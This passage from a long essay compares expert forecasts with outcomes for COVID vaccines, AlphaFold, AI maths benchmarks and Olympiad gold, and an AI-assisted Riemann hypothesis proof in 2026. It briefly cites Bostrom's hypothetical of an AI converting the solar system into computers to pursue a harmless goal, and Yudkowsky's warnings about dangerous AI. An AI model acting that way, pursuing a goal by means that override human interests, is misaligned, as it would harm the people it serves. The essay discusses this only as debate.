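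McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, reached a similar date using a different method. They interviewed experts, put the answers into a model of all the vaccines in development, and estimated a 50 percent chance of an approvable vaccine by the end of April 2021. This estimate's agreement with the other forecasts only modestly supports any of them, because all three teams asked similar people who had read the same news.

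### How a vaccine took 326 days

Someone relying only on the historical record would have done far worse than these experts. *A Revisit to the Research Updates of Drugs, Vaccines, and Bioinformatics Approaches*, a review written before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, put the usual time for a new vaccine at 4 to 28 years. It also cited a New York Times estimate of 2036, which allowed for research, trials, factories, approval and distribution. *Pandemic preparedness and response*, a survey of experts on future outbreaks, reports that the first vaccines won approval within 326 days after the virus's genome was sequenced.

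Some of the work was complete before the pandemic began. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a piece of the virus. Scientists need only the virus's genome to design such a vaccine, and Chinese researchers published it in January 2020. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter mRNA so that it provoked less inflammation. Research on two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had identified the protein to copy and a way to hold it in the right shape. *An Overview of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era* credits both lines of research with shortening the schedule. Moderna injected its first volunteer in mid-March.

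Government money removed much of the waiting between stages. A company normally finishes one trial, studies the results and raises funds before it starts the next, and it builds a factory only once the vaccine looks likely to sell. In 2020 governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could overlap their trials and make doses while the trials ran. When Moderna began its final trial on 27 July, the American government gave it another $472 million, according to a list of events in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*.

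The pandemic itself also made the trials faster. Researchers measure a vaccine's efficacy by comparing infections in two groups:

efficacy = 1 − (rate of illness among the vaccinated ÷ rate among those given a placebo)

Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial put roughly equal numbers of people in each group and counted 8 cases among the vaccinated and 162 among those given a placebo, so the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. A trial like this needs a certain number of cases before it can produce a result. With a rare disease that might take years, but Covid-19 was common enough in the autumn of 2020 that it took a few months.

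The authorisation in December 2020 was a breakthrough in one respect, since no regulator had previously authorised an mRNA vaccine for people. But forecasters in June mainly had to estimate how fast a known process could go. The main idea was fifteen years old, and three candidate vaccines had already reached their final trials. McAndrew and colleagues suggest that their forecasters relied too much on the timelines of earlier vaccines. The experts had clearly discounted most of that history, or they would have said 2024 at the earliest, but they seem not to have discounted it quite enough.

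Even so, their caution was reasonable. The experts Kane and colleagues surveyed gave a median 40 percent chance that the first large trial would show no benefit. Safety worries interrupted two other companies' trials that autumn, and in 2021 an mRNA vaccine from the German company CureVac proved only about 48 percent effective. If Pfizer's vaccine had performed like CureVac's, the experts' dates might now look about right.

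### Protein structures and the jump of 2018

On 30 November 2020, just before the first vaccine authorisations, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. Biologists had been trying for about fifty years to calculate it from the sequence of amino acids.

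The test was a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have found, or soon will, but have not published. They send out the amino acid sequences, and teams return predicted structures. Assessors then overlay each prediction on the real structure and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, roughly the width of an atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

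The hardest targets are proteins with no known relative whose shape a program could copy. The best team's median score on these targets stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. AlphaFold scored just under 60 on them in 2018, its first contest. It made the best prediction for 25 of the 43 hardest targets, while the next team did so for three. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold scored 87 on the hardest targets and 92.4 across all targets.

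Several leading biologists said they had expected a much longer wait. Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. Janet Thornton, who had worked on protein structure since the 1970s, had begun to think that nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime, and Moult had wondered whether the field would ever solve it. These are memories, offered in the excitement of the announcement, so they resemble Wilbur Wright's banquet speech more than the vaccine surveys. No poll of biologists from before 2018 has turned up to check them against.

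Anyone who took the 2018 result seriously would have been much less surprised. Extending the previous decade's flat scores gave about 40 for 2020. Repeating the gain from the 2018 contest gave a score in the high 70s for 2020 and more than 90 for 2022. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who worked on the same problem, wrote within days of the 2018 contest that it had produced roughly twice the usual progress. He thought two more contests at that pace might be enough to get the overall shapes of proteins right, but it took only one.

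The 2018 result was a visible sign of progress, but not a conclusive one. One jump can come from a one-off improvement, and the 2018 program still got many proteins badly wrong. It used a neural network to estimate the distances between pairs of amino acids, then searched for a shape that fitted them. Other teams already used a cruder version of this idea. For 2020 DeepMind replaced most of the system with a network that produced the structure directly, and outsiders could not have known in 2018 how well that would work. They did know that a large, well-funded team had entered the field and won at its first attempt. Computer Go had followed the same course, with years of slow progress before a new method appeared and a company was willing to pay to develop it.

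### From 7 percent to 50 percent in a day

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged a contest to forecast scores on four tests of AI. One test, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best program could then solve 6.9 percent of them. Steinhardt's group had helped to create MATH, and at least one person had told the group it was pointless because it was so far beyond programs' abilities.

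About 60 to 70 people on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate forecasts, predicted the best MATH score for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They expected 12.7 percent in 2022, 21 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025. Steinhardt found the last figure surprisingly high. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3 percent, so nearly four years of expected progress took less than one year.

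The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They expected a score of 57.1 percent, and the result was 67.5 percent. This result and the previous one both fell outside the ranges to which the forecasters had given a 90 percent chance. Their forecasts were slightly too low for a test of recognising actions in videos, and slightly too high for one that uses pictures altered to fool a program.

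Small prizes may have limited their effort, since each question was worth about $20 to the average participant, but that can't be the whole explanation. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and the group gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3 percent even by 2026.

The jump on MATH came from a single Google program, Minerva. Google trained a large language model further on mathematical text and had it write out its reasoning step by step. Minerva also attempted each problem many times and gave the most common answer. Researchers published the step-by-step and repeated-attempt techniques early in 2022, after the forecasts but before Minerva, so an attentive observer could have guessed that somebody would combine them.

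Google released Minerva on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) puts the previous record at 7 percent. If Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high, and the contest might have become an example of excessive optimism about AI. When a quantity rises in jumps, a forecast for a single date can look too high or too low by chance, which is a reason to look at the whole series. The later scores leave little doubt that the forecasts were too low. The best result for June 2023 was 69.6 percent, against the original forecast of 21 percent.

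Steinhardt's own forecasts, made in July 2022, were much better. The 2023 scores were at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models, more mathematical training data and better prompting, and estimated how many points each might add. Most of these improvements happened, although he forgot that newer models would also train on more general text.

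Hypermind's forecasters had also seen the first surprise, but they again badly underestimated performance on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5 percent, and the result was 86.4 percent. Steinhardt had already calculated that combining two published methods would give 74.2 percent, so even forecasters who expected no new ideas should have given a higher number.

### Odds on the Mathematical Olympiad

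The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, requires proofs, whereas MATH tests final answers. Contestants get six problems over two days, and about one in twelve wins a gold medal.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in late 2021 about whether AI improves in sudden jumps or fairly smoothly. They looked for an event on which their predictions differed and settled on whether an AI capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would exist by 2025. Christiano recorded the odds early the next year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance below 8 percent. Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent but said he would want to look into the matter before naming a higher figure.

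Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky should earn one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold. Yudkowsky had put the probability at 16 percent and Christiano at 8 percent, so a win would be two-to-one evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, and log₂(16/8) = 1. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits, because both had expected that outcome. These payoffs made the bet fair, but it could not settle much, since even Yudkowsky had put the odds at about five to one against a win.

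In July 2024 DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points on the International Math Olympiad problems, one short of gold. People had translated the problems into a formal language for them, and the systems took up to three days on one problem, far longer than contestants get. At some point after September 2024, the price on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* implied a 45 percent chance of gold by the end of 2025. Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI pointed out in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that no AI had yet reached gold but that the starting point was already high.

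In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold level at the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A Google DeepMind model reached the same score, 35 out of 42.

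Yudkowsky gave the better odds, but the results fit his idea of sudden jumps less well. DeepMind's systems had come within one point of gold in 2024, and different models from two companies reached it a year later under stricter conditions. Anyone following the scores each year would have seen rapid progress in a fairly clear direction, although the 2025 result looks like a leap when compared only with the forecasts of 2022.

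### The tournament of 2022

Superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also gave odds on an Olympiad gold medal. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, debated and revised them. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises its 2025 report on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then.

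Four of those questions were about AI test results. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages of text.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Olympiad result by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

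Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500. This calculation assumes the results were independent, but better language models raise every score at once, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Both groups still gave that surprise too little weight, and the superforecasters gave it much less than the experts did.

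The superforecasters erred partly because their information was out of date. In their first round of forecasts for MATH, they gave only a 5 percent chance of a score above 55 percent in 2024. According to Steinhardt, they had missed Minerva, which had already reached 50 percent. The AI experts seem to have known about it. Engineers who called flight distant in 1905 had also missed an existing result, but Minerva's was no secret. Both groups also underestimated spending. For the most expensive AI training run up to 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million, but OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

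Some participants later complained about the quality of the debate. One said the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one, and another remembered a forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever be born. Such stories can't show how common careless answers were, but they are a reason not to treat 2.3 percent as the best human judgment could have done.

Forecasters made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

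The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, and the two groups scored almost the same overall. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, and the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Accuracy was not clearly related to people's beliefs about the risk of catastrophe later in the century.

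Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast may have beaten the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that changed slowly. A rule that never predicts a breakthrough will score well on such questions even though it would miss any breakthrough that happened.

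### Trends, base rates and new methods

In some of these cases, forecasters had no reliable trend to extend. In 2021 MATH was a new test with few past scores, and in 2022 no program had a series of Olympiad scores. Protein structure prediction had a long series of results, but the first ten or so years were a misleading guide to later progress. In each case a new method changed the rate of progress. Few people could have named the method in advance, but forecasters could have allowed for the possibility of one.

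Choosing a better reference class can improve a forecast. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that scores on an earlier language test, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3 percent to 49 percent within about a year of its publication. Forecasters who had looked up how fast programs improved on other new tests would probably have given a wider range for MATH. Many superforecasters in the tournament seem to have relied instead on the long history of exaggerated claims about AI. One superforecaster who took part recalled that many of the others suspected the latest progress was more hype. The editors of *The Engineer* had reasoned this way about flight in 1890, and powered flight did not arrive for another thirteen years.

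The vaccine experts made a milder version of this mistake. They knew about the new method and most of the plan, but all the vaccines they could use for comparison had been developed with less money and less urgency. Nobody had tried to develop a vaccine so quickly before, so they had no base rate for how much time the extra money would save.

Expecting faster progress in every field, as the MATH results might suggest, would have made the carbon-capture forecasts even worse. Hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines are expensive physical equipment, and forecasters seem to have expected costs to fall and construction to grow much faster than they did. Albright's judges and the army scientists who scored Kott and Perconti's list had found the same difference between computing and other fields.

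Knowing about past underestimates of AI has not prevented new ones. In mid-January 2026, a forecaster predicted the length of software tasks AI would be able to complete that year. By early March, the prediction already looked clearly too conservative, the forecaster reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

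## The Riemann hypothesis and the forecasts before it, 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. Days earlier the median forecast on Metaculus had been 2035. About a month earlier Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ... and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, those with a real and an imaginary part. As Maier (2026) states it in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2, apart from some trivial cases. These zeros determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their average pattern. A standard formula estimates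 about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the error in such estimates never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which for a million is 1,000.

Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that depend on the hypothesis being true. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. *The Riemann Hypothesis*, a scholarly survey from February 2026, calls it "perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics".

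Although a theorem is not a technology, it tests forecasting more cleanly than most technologies do. Flight arrived in any of three years, depending on how it is defined, and driverless taxis needed permits and customers as well as working cars, which a proof does not. Almost every mathematician already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so forecasters mainly had to predict when it would be proved.

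### A proof checked within a day

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and a four-page letter instead of a conventional paper. One expert told Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* that Alpöge's outline of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

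The maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that dozens of people compiled the code, and two programs confirmed that its final theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis that specialists had already vetted for Mathlib. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) records a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

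Anyone with enough computing power could check Alpöge's proof without trusting him, whereas sceptics of the Wright brothers had to find witnesses or sign a contract.

The proof is still hard to understand. Rubinstein's working guide to it, written with three AI systems, already ran to 265 pages on 22 November and still left thirteen statements without a conventional proof. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), arguing that having a proof and understanding it are now two different things, and that Alpöge could hardly have thrown the proof away.

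The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet accepted the problem as solved. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance", but added that the road to "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute also defended its unhurried way of judging solutions. The proof arrived on 20 November 2026 if arrival means the first documented demonstration, but it may be years away if arrival means that mathematicians understand and accept the argument.

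### The forecasts and the year's results

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help solve one. The panel included more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports median probabilities for 2030 of 20.4 percent among the experts and 20.5 percent among the superforecasters.

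The following May, OpenAI announced that a language model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. In September OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, a Millennium problem that asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. On 6 October it released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706, while Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts.

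The table lists these events alongside the forecasts. The Metaculus dates come from Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the superforecasters' 10 percent comes from Williams.

| Date | Forecast | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Experts and superforecasters: about 20% that AI helps solve a Millennium problem by 2030 | |
| 20 May 2026 | | OpenAI announces the Erdős unit distance result |
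| July 2026 | Metaculus: Riemann hypothesis resolved in the 2040s | |
| August 2026 | | Claude attempts the Riemann hypothesis and fails, but finds a related result |
| September 2026 | | OpenAI solves Navier–Stokes |
| 6 October 2026 | | OpenAI releases some 700 results |
| About a month before the proof | Tao: an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 | |
| Autumn 2026 | Superforecasters: 10% that any further Millennium problem falls by the end of the year | |
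| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus: 2035 | Alpöge and Claude finish the proof in private |
| 20 November 2026 | | Alpöge announces the proof |

### How wrong the forecasts were

FRI's panel had to count a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepted the solution. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on FRI's research, read those rules and put the probability for 2027 at only 2 percent. He will almost certainly be proved right, even though AI had helped to solve two of the problems by November 2026. Nobody can score the panel's 20 percent forecast for 2030 yet, and some members' forecasts may reflect how slowly the institute works.

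Mayland's own figure for 2030 was 40 percent, twice the median. The biggest influence on it was a remark early in 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. Hassabis was promoting his company's work, as Dostert had done with machine translation, but Navier–Stokes was solved only a couple of months after the date he suggested, though not by his company.

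The superforecasters' 10 percent is easier to defend than it first appears, because it was consistent with the Metaculus date, though both forecasts were too cautious. Suppose the superforecasters gave their estimate with three months of the year left, when five Millennium problems remained. If all five were equally likely to be solved and the hazard rate was constant, each had a median wait of about eight years. That puts the median date for the Riemann hypothesis in late 2034, close to the Metaculus date, and gives it about a 2 percent chance of being solved before the new year.

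A forecaster who looked only at 2026, not the previous century, would have given a much higher figure. Between May, when a language model first resolved a well-known problem, and early September, AI solved one of the six Millennium problems then open. At that rate, there was about an even chance that at least one of the other five would be solved in the last three months of the year. The calculation is weak, because one success is little evidence of a rate and starting the count in May, when the successes began, makes the rate look high, but it was still a reason to go above 10 percent.

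Mowshowitz partly excuses the Metaculus forecast. Many people who enter a forecast there never return to update it, so active forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than 2035, though he does not think they expected one close to 2026. The median had moved forward by at least five years since July. When a forecast keeps moving in the same direction, forecasters should ask why they haven't already moved it further, although a run of surprising news can produce the same pattern by chance.

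A median also doesn't show how likely forecasters think an early breakthrough is. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) concerns a different event, in which an AI working alone settles any Millennium problem and a journal publishes the proof. Its median was also 2035, but its 17 forecasters together gave a 26.5 percent chance that the event would happen before 2030.

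Tao's 2050 is looser than any of these. He said that an AI-assisted proof might come then, but like Wilbur Wright's fifty years, this was a round number with no probability attached. In a March interview that Williams quotes, he had given a reason to expect a long wait. He said mathematicians were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created", or else a new connection found between distant fields. This is a better argument than not seeing how to do it, but it doesn't give a date, because nobody knew how quickly AI could find such a connection.

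Claude did no better in a forecast that Mowshowitz reproduces. It gave an effort like Alpöge's a 0.05 percent chance of succeeding within 40 days and dismissed anything above 0.5 percent as badly miscalibrated. AI Impacts' estimate that famous conjectures have a half-life of 117 years implies a chance of about 0.07 percent over 40 days, so Claude's forecast was close to the historical rate, with no allowance for AI. Claude later reviewed its mistakes and found that the largest was failing to treat the question itself as evidence. People are more likely to ask whether a breakthrough will happen in the next 40 days if they have heard that it may already have happened.

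### When Alpöge could see the end

In August, even Anthropic's evidence suggested that the hypothesis was out of reach. The company had asked Claude to attempt it, and Claude failed but produced a new result about the zeta function. Anthropic said that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined this result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a fair description of the result, but the proof came about three months later.

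Alpöge's letter includes a rough timeline, which Claude compiled for him afterwards. It begins on 6 October with an argument in OpenAI's release that Alpöge recognised as part of an older method. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, which behave like the whole numbers in many ways but are easier to work with. The Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov later found a simple way to do it. To show that an equation has few solutions, he built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and does so several times over, as x³ does at x = 0. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it has m repeated zeros at each of N solutions, then:

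N ≤ D/m

The more repeats there are, the tighter the limit becomes. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but they had no good equivalent of differentiating a whole number. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge credits Claude with a way around this. Claude chained together operations called theta lifts, each of which acts as one more repeat. For a sum over the primes up to X, it proposed chaining √X theta lifts.

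Alpöge wrote that only a new proof of the function-field version, which the timeline dates to 19 October or later, made him sure the problem would be solved. He and Claude finished on the night of 15 November, so the person closest to the work had at most about four weeks' warning. As a student, he had expected to take on the problem decades later. Both facts fit Yudkowsky's claim that a solution feels distant until it is very close. But Alpöge's account is a recollection, written within days of the success by someone who had hardly slept, and he warned that he might have to correct parts of the timeline.

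Outsiders had some of the same evidence. The argument that prompted Alpöge's work became public on 6 October, the same day OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker hypothesis says that the real parts of the zeros are all below some fixed number less than 1, whereas the full hypothesis requires them to be exactly 1/2. Forecasters did not need to follow either proof to see that AI had made progress on the problem. But they could not tell from a proof of the weaker version how much harder the full one was, and few people could have recognised the OpenAI argument as a piece of Stepanov's method.

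They did not have Alpöge's tools. According to Häggström, Alpöge used an unreleased Claude model, and Persiflage cannot tell how much of the achievement came from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power. The final secret lasted only a few days. Alpöge asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce the proof, and wrote that there was "a constraint to respect" without naming it. The Chinese technology writer 听雨 (2026) reports in *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* that Anthropic had completed its stock-market listing a few hours before Alpöge uploaded the code.

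Better tools for checking mathematics also helped to close the gap. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) starts from a rule of thumb that a person needs forty hours to translate one page of an undergraduate textbook into code that a computer can check. If a page of research takes twenty times as long, OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have taken a person 132,800 hours, whereas OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The multiplier is a guess, but even a much smaller one would leave a large saving in time. Without that speed, nobody could have turned Alpöge's argument into 17 million lines of code within weeks, and mathematicians might still be deciding whether to read it.

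### Masullo's unfinished manuscript

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned that a few of their colleagues had been studying another possible proof for months. Alessandro Masullo, a former student of Conrad's, had spent about twelve years on a 940-page manuscript without using AI. In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, wrote that Conrad had been checking the manuscript closely and that it was "so far looking good". They had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it before telling the public.

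A forecaster who predicted in July that the proof would come in the 2040s apparently knew nothing of this, and knowing might not have helped. Maier notes that every year people claim to have proved the hypothesis, and almost all of them are wrong. Suppose that one such claim in a thousand is right, and that a careful expert is fifty times as likely to speak well of a correct proof as of a flawed one. After Conrad's favourable report, the chance that Masullo was right would still be only about 5 percent.

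Persiflage had heard rumours since about 2017 that Masullo could prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis and several other great conjectures. The reports made him doubt that anything would come of the rumours, though he had never met Masullo and says he could be wrong.

His doubts look reasonable so far. Masullo said the draft was not ready to circulate and that he knew it contained many errors. Mathematicians using AI reported problems about eight hours after it appeared, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026). The section that should contain the main theorem was still a placeholder. Conrad says a major revision is under way. Persiflage cautions that AI systems often raise serious-sounding objections to mistakes that an author can easily fix, so the manuscript may yet succeed.

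Masullo's manuscript qualifies Yudkowsky's point about peak knowledge by showing that people with private information can also be mistaken. An outsider who believed every rumour of a hidden breakthrough would have expected the Riemann hypothesis to be settled in 2017.

### The market for P versus NP

After the proof, Patrick McKenzie, a writer on technology and finance, noticed that a prediction market's odds that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 had risen from 5 percent to more than 50 percent in a week. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, but he also thinks 5 percent was too low.

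Raising a forecast from 5 to 50 percent multiplies the odds by nineteen, from 1 to 19 to even. To justify that, the news about Riemann would have to be nineteen times as likely if P versus NP is solved by the end of 2027 as if it isn't. The proof was evidence that AI can solve great problems. But in many scenarios where AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, P versus NP remains unsolved until 2029 or 2035, so a factor of nineteen seems high. Computer scientists have also proved that several standard kinds of argument cannot settle P versus NP, and a theorem about primes does not remove those obstacles.

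The market's prices were also hard to reconcile with each other. On 25 November they implied a 16 percent chance of a verified resolution in the 37 days left in 2026. If the chance before 2028 was 50 percent, traders were giving each later 37-day stretch through 2027 only about 5 percent. Rumours of an imminent solution could explain that pattern. Without such rumours, it looks like excitement. Mowshowitz thinks the price for 2026 was too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

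Changing some mathematical forecasts after November was clearly right. AI Impacts found that a sudden jump often comes with faster growth, and a forecaster who changed none would have learned nothing from missing this one.

### The warning named in advance

In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky responded to the proof by calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argues that with earlier results one could ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the one people had most often named beforehand.

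If he is right, critics can't make the usual complaint that the proof was chosen as a striking case only afterwards. There is some evidence that people named it in advance, but less than he suggests. In 2024 Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet". Williams also points to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI converts the solar system into computing material to prove it. Bostrom's story is about an AI pursuing a harmless goal by disastrous means, and doesn't imply that every AI able to find the proof is dangerous. After an event, people can easily remember more predictions of it than were made. Häggström, who shares Yudkowsky's alarm, meant to cite a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as a third example, but when he checked, he found that Alexander had written about P versus NP.

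One reply to the alarm was that if AI solved the problem sooner than people expected, perhaps the problem was easier than they expected. Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on the dangers of AI with Yudkowsky, accepted this and added that more efficient methods for building AI might then turn out to be "easier than expected" too. His answer is reasonable, since experts who misjudged one hard problem may have misjudged another, but it does not show that they have. Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of exchange in his 2017 essay.

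Marcus's *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) makes a stronger case against the alarm. He notes that an exceptional mathematician guided the work, and that Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing like these tools. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an astonishing feat that changed little outside chess. In 2024, Marcus had criticised an OpenAI employee for suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. He underestimated that possibility, but his mistake does not make his argument about other fields wrong.

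His point about human guidance is only partly convincing. Alpöge chose the direction and brought together the first ideas, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The comparison with Deep Blue is also imperfect, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model. The point about checking is harder to answer. An AI can use Lean to check whether a proof is right without waiting for a person, and very few other kinds of work allow this.

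Yudkowsky does not really dispute this. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI. He compares the proof to a company's announcement that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is not enough for a weapon, though the same process could enrich it further. Häggström likewise argues that the skills AI needs for mathematics overlap with those it needs for AI research. Marcus and Yudkowsky therefore agree that testable work will advance fastest, and their important disagreement is over how much of AI research is testable. Researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but each trial may need expensive computers and weeks of waiting, and a better score does not always mean a better model.

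## What carries over to general AI and to safety research

In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London about when machines would reach something like human-level intelligence. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most of them said fifty years or more. They were right, since fifty years later no machine could do nearly all intellectual work. Simon and Newell had promised far more in 1957 and were wrong. Comparisons of AGI to flight and fission should therefore account for how often people in AI who said "not for decades" have been correct.

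### How researchers' dates have moved

AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. Yudkowsky took his figures of 44 and 121 years from the first, in 2016, when about a fifth of the researchers contacted replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the results, gives 122 years for occupations. Later rounds repeated both questions. Grace and colleagues give these median dates, except that the 2016 date for occupations comes from adding 122 years:

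| Survey | Machines better at every task | Machines better in every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

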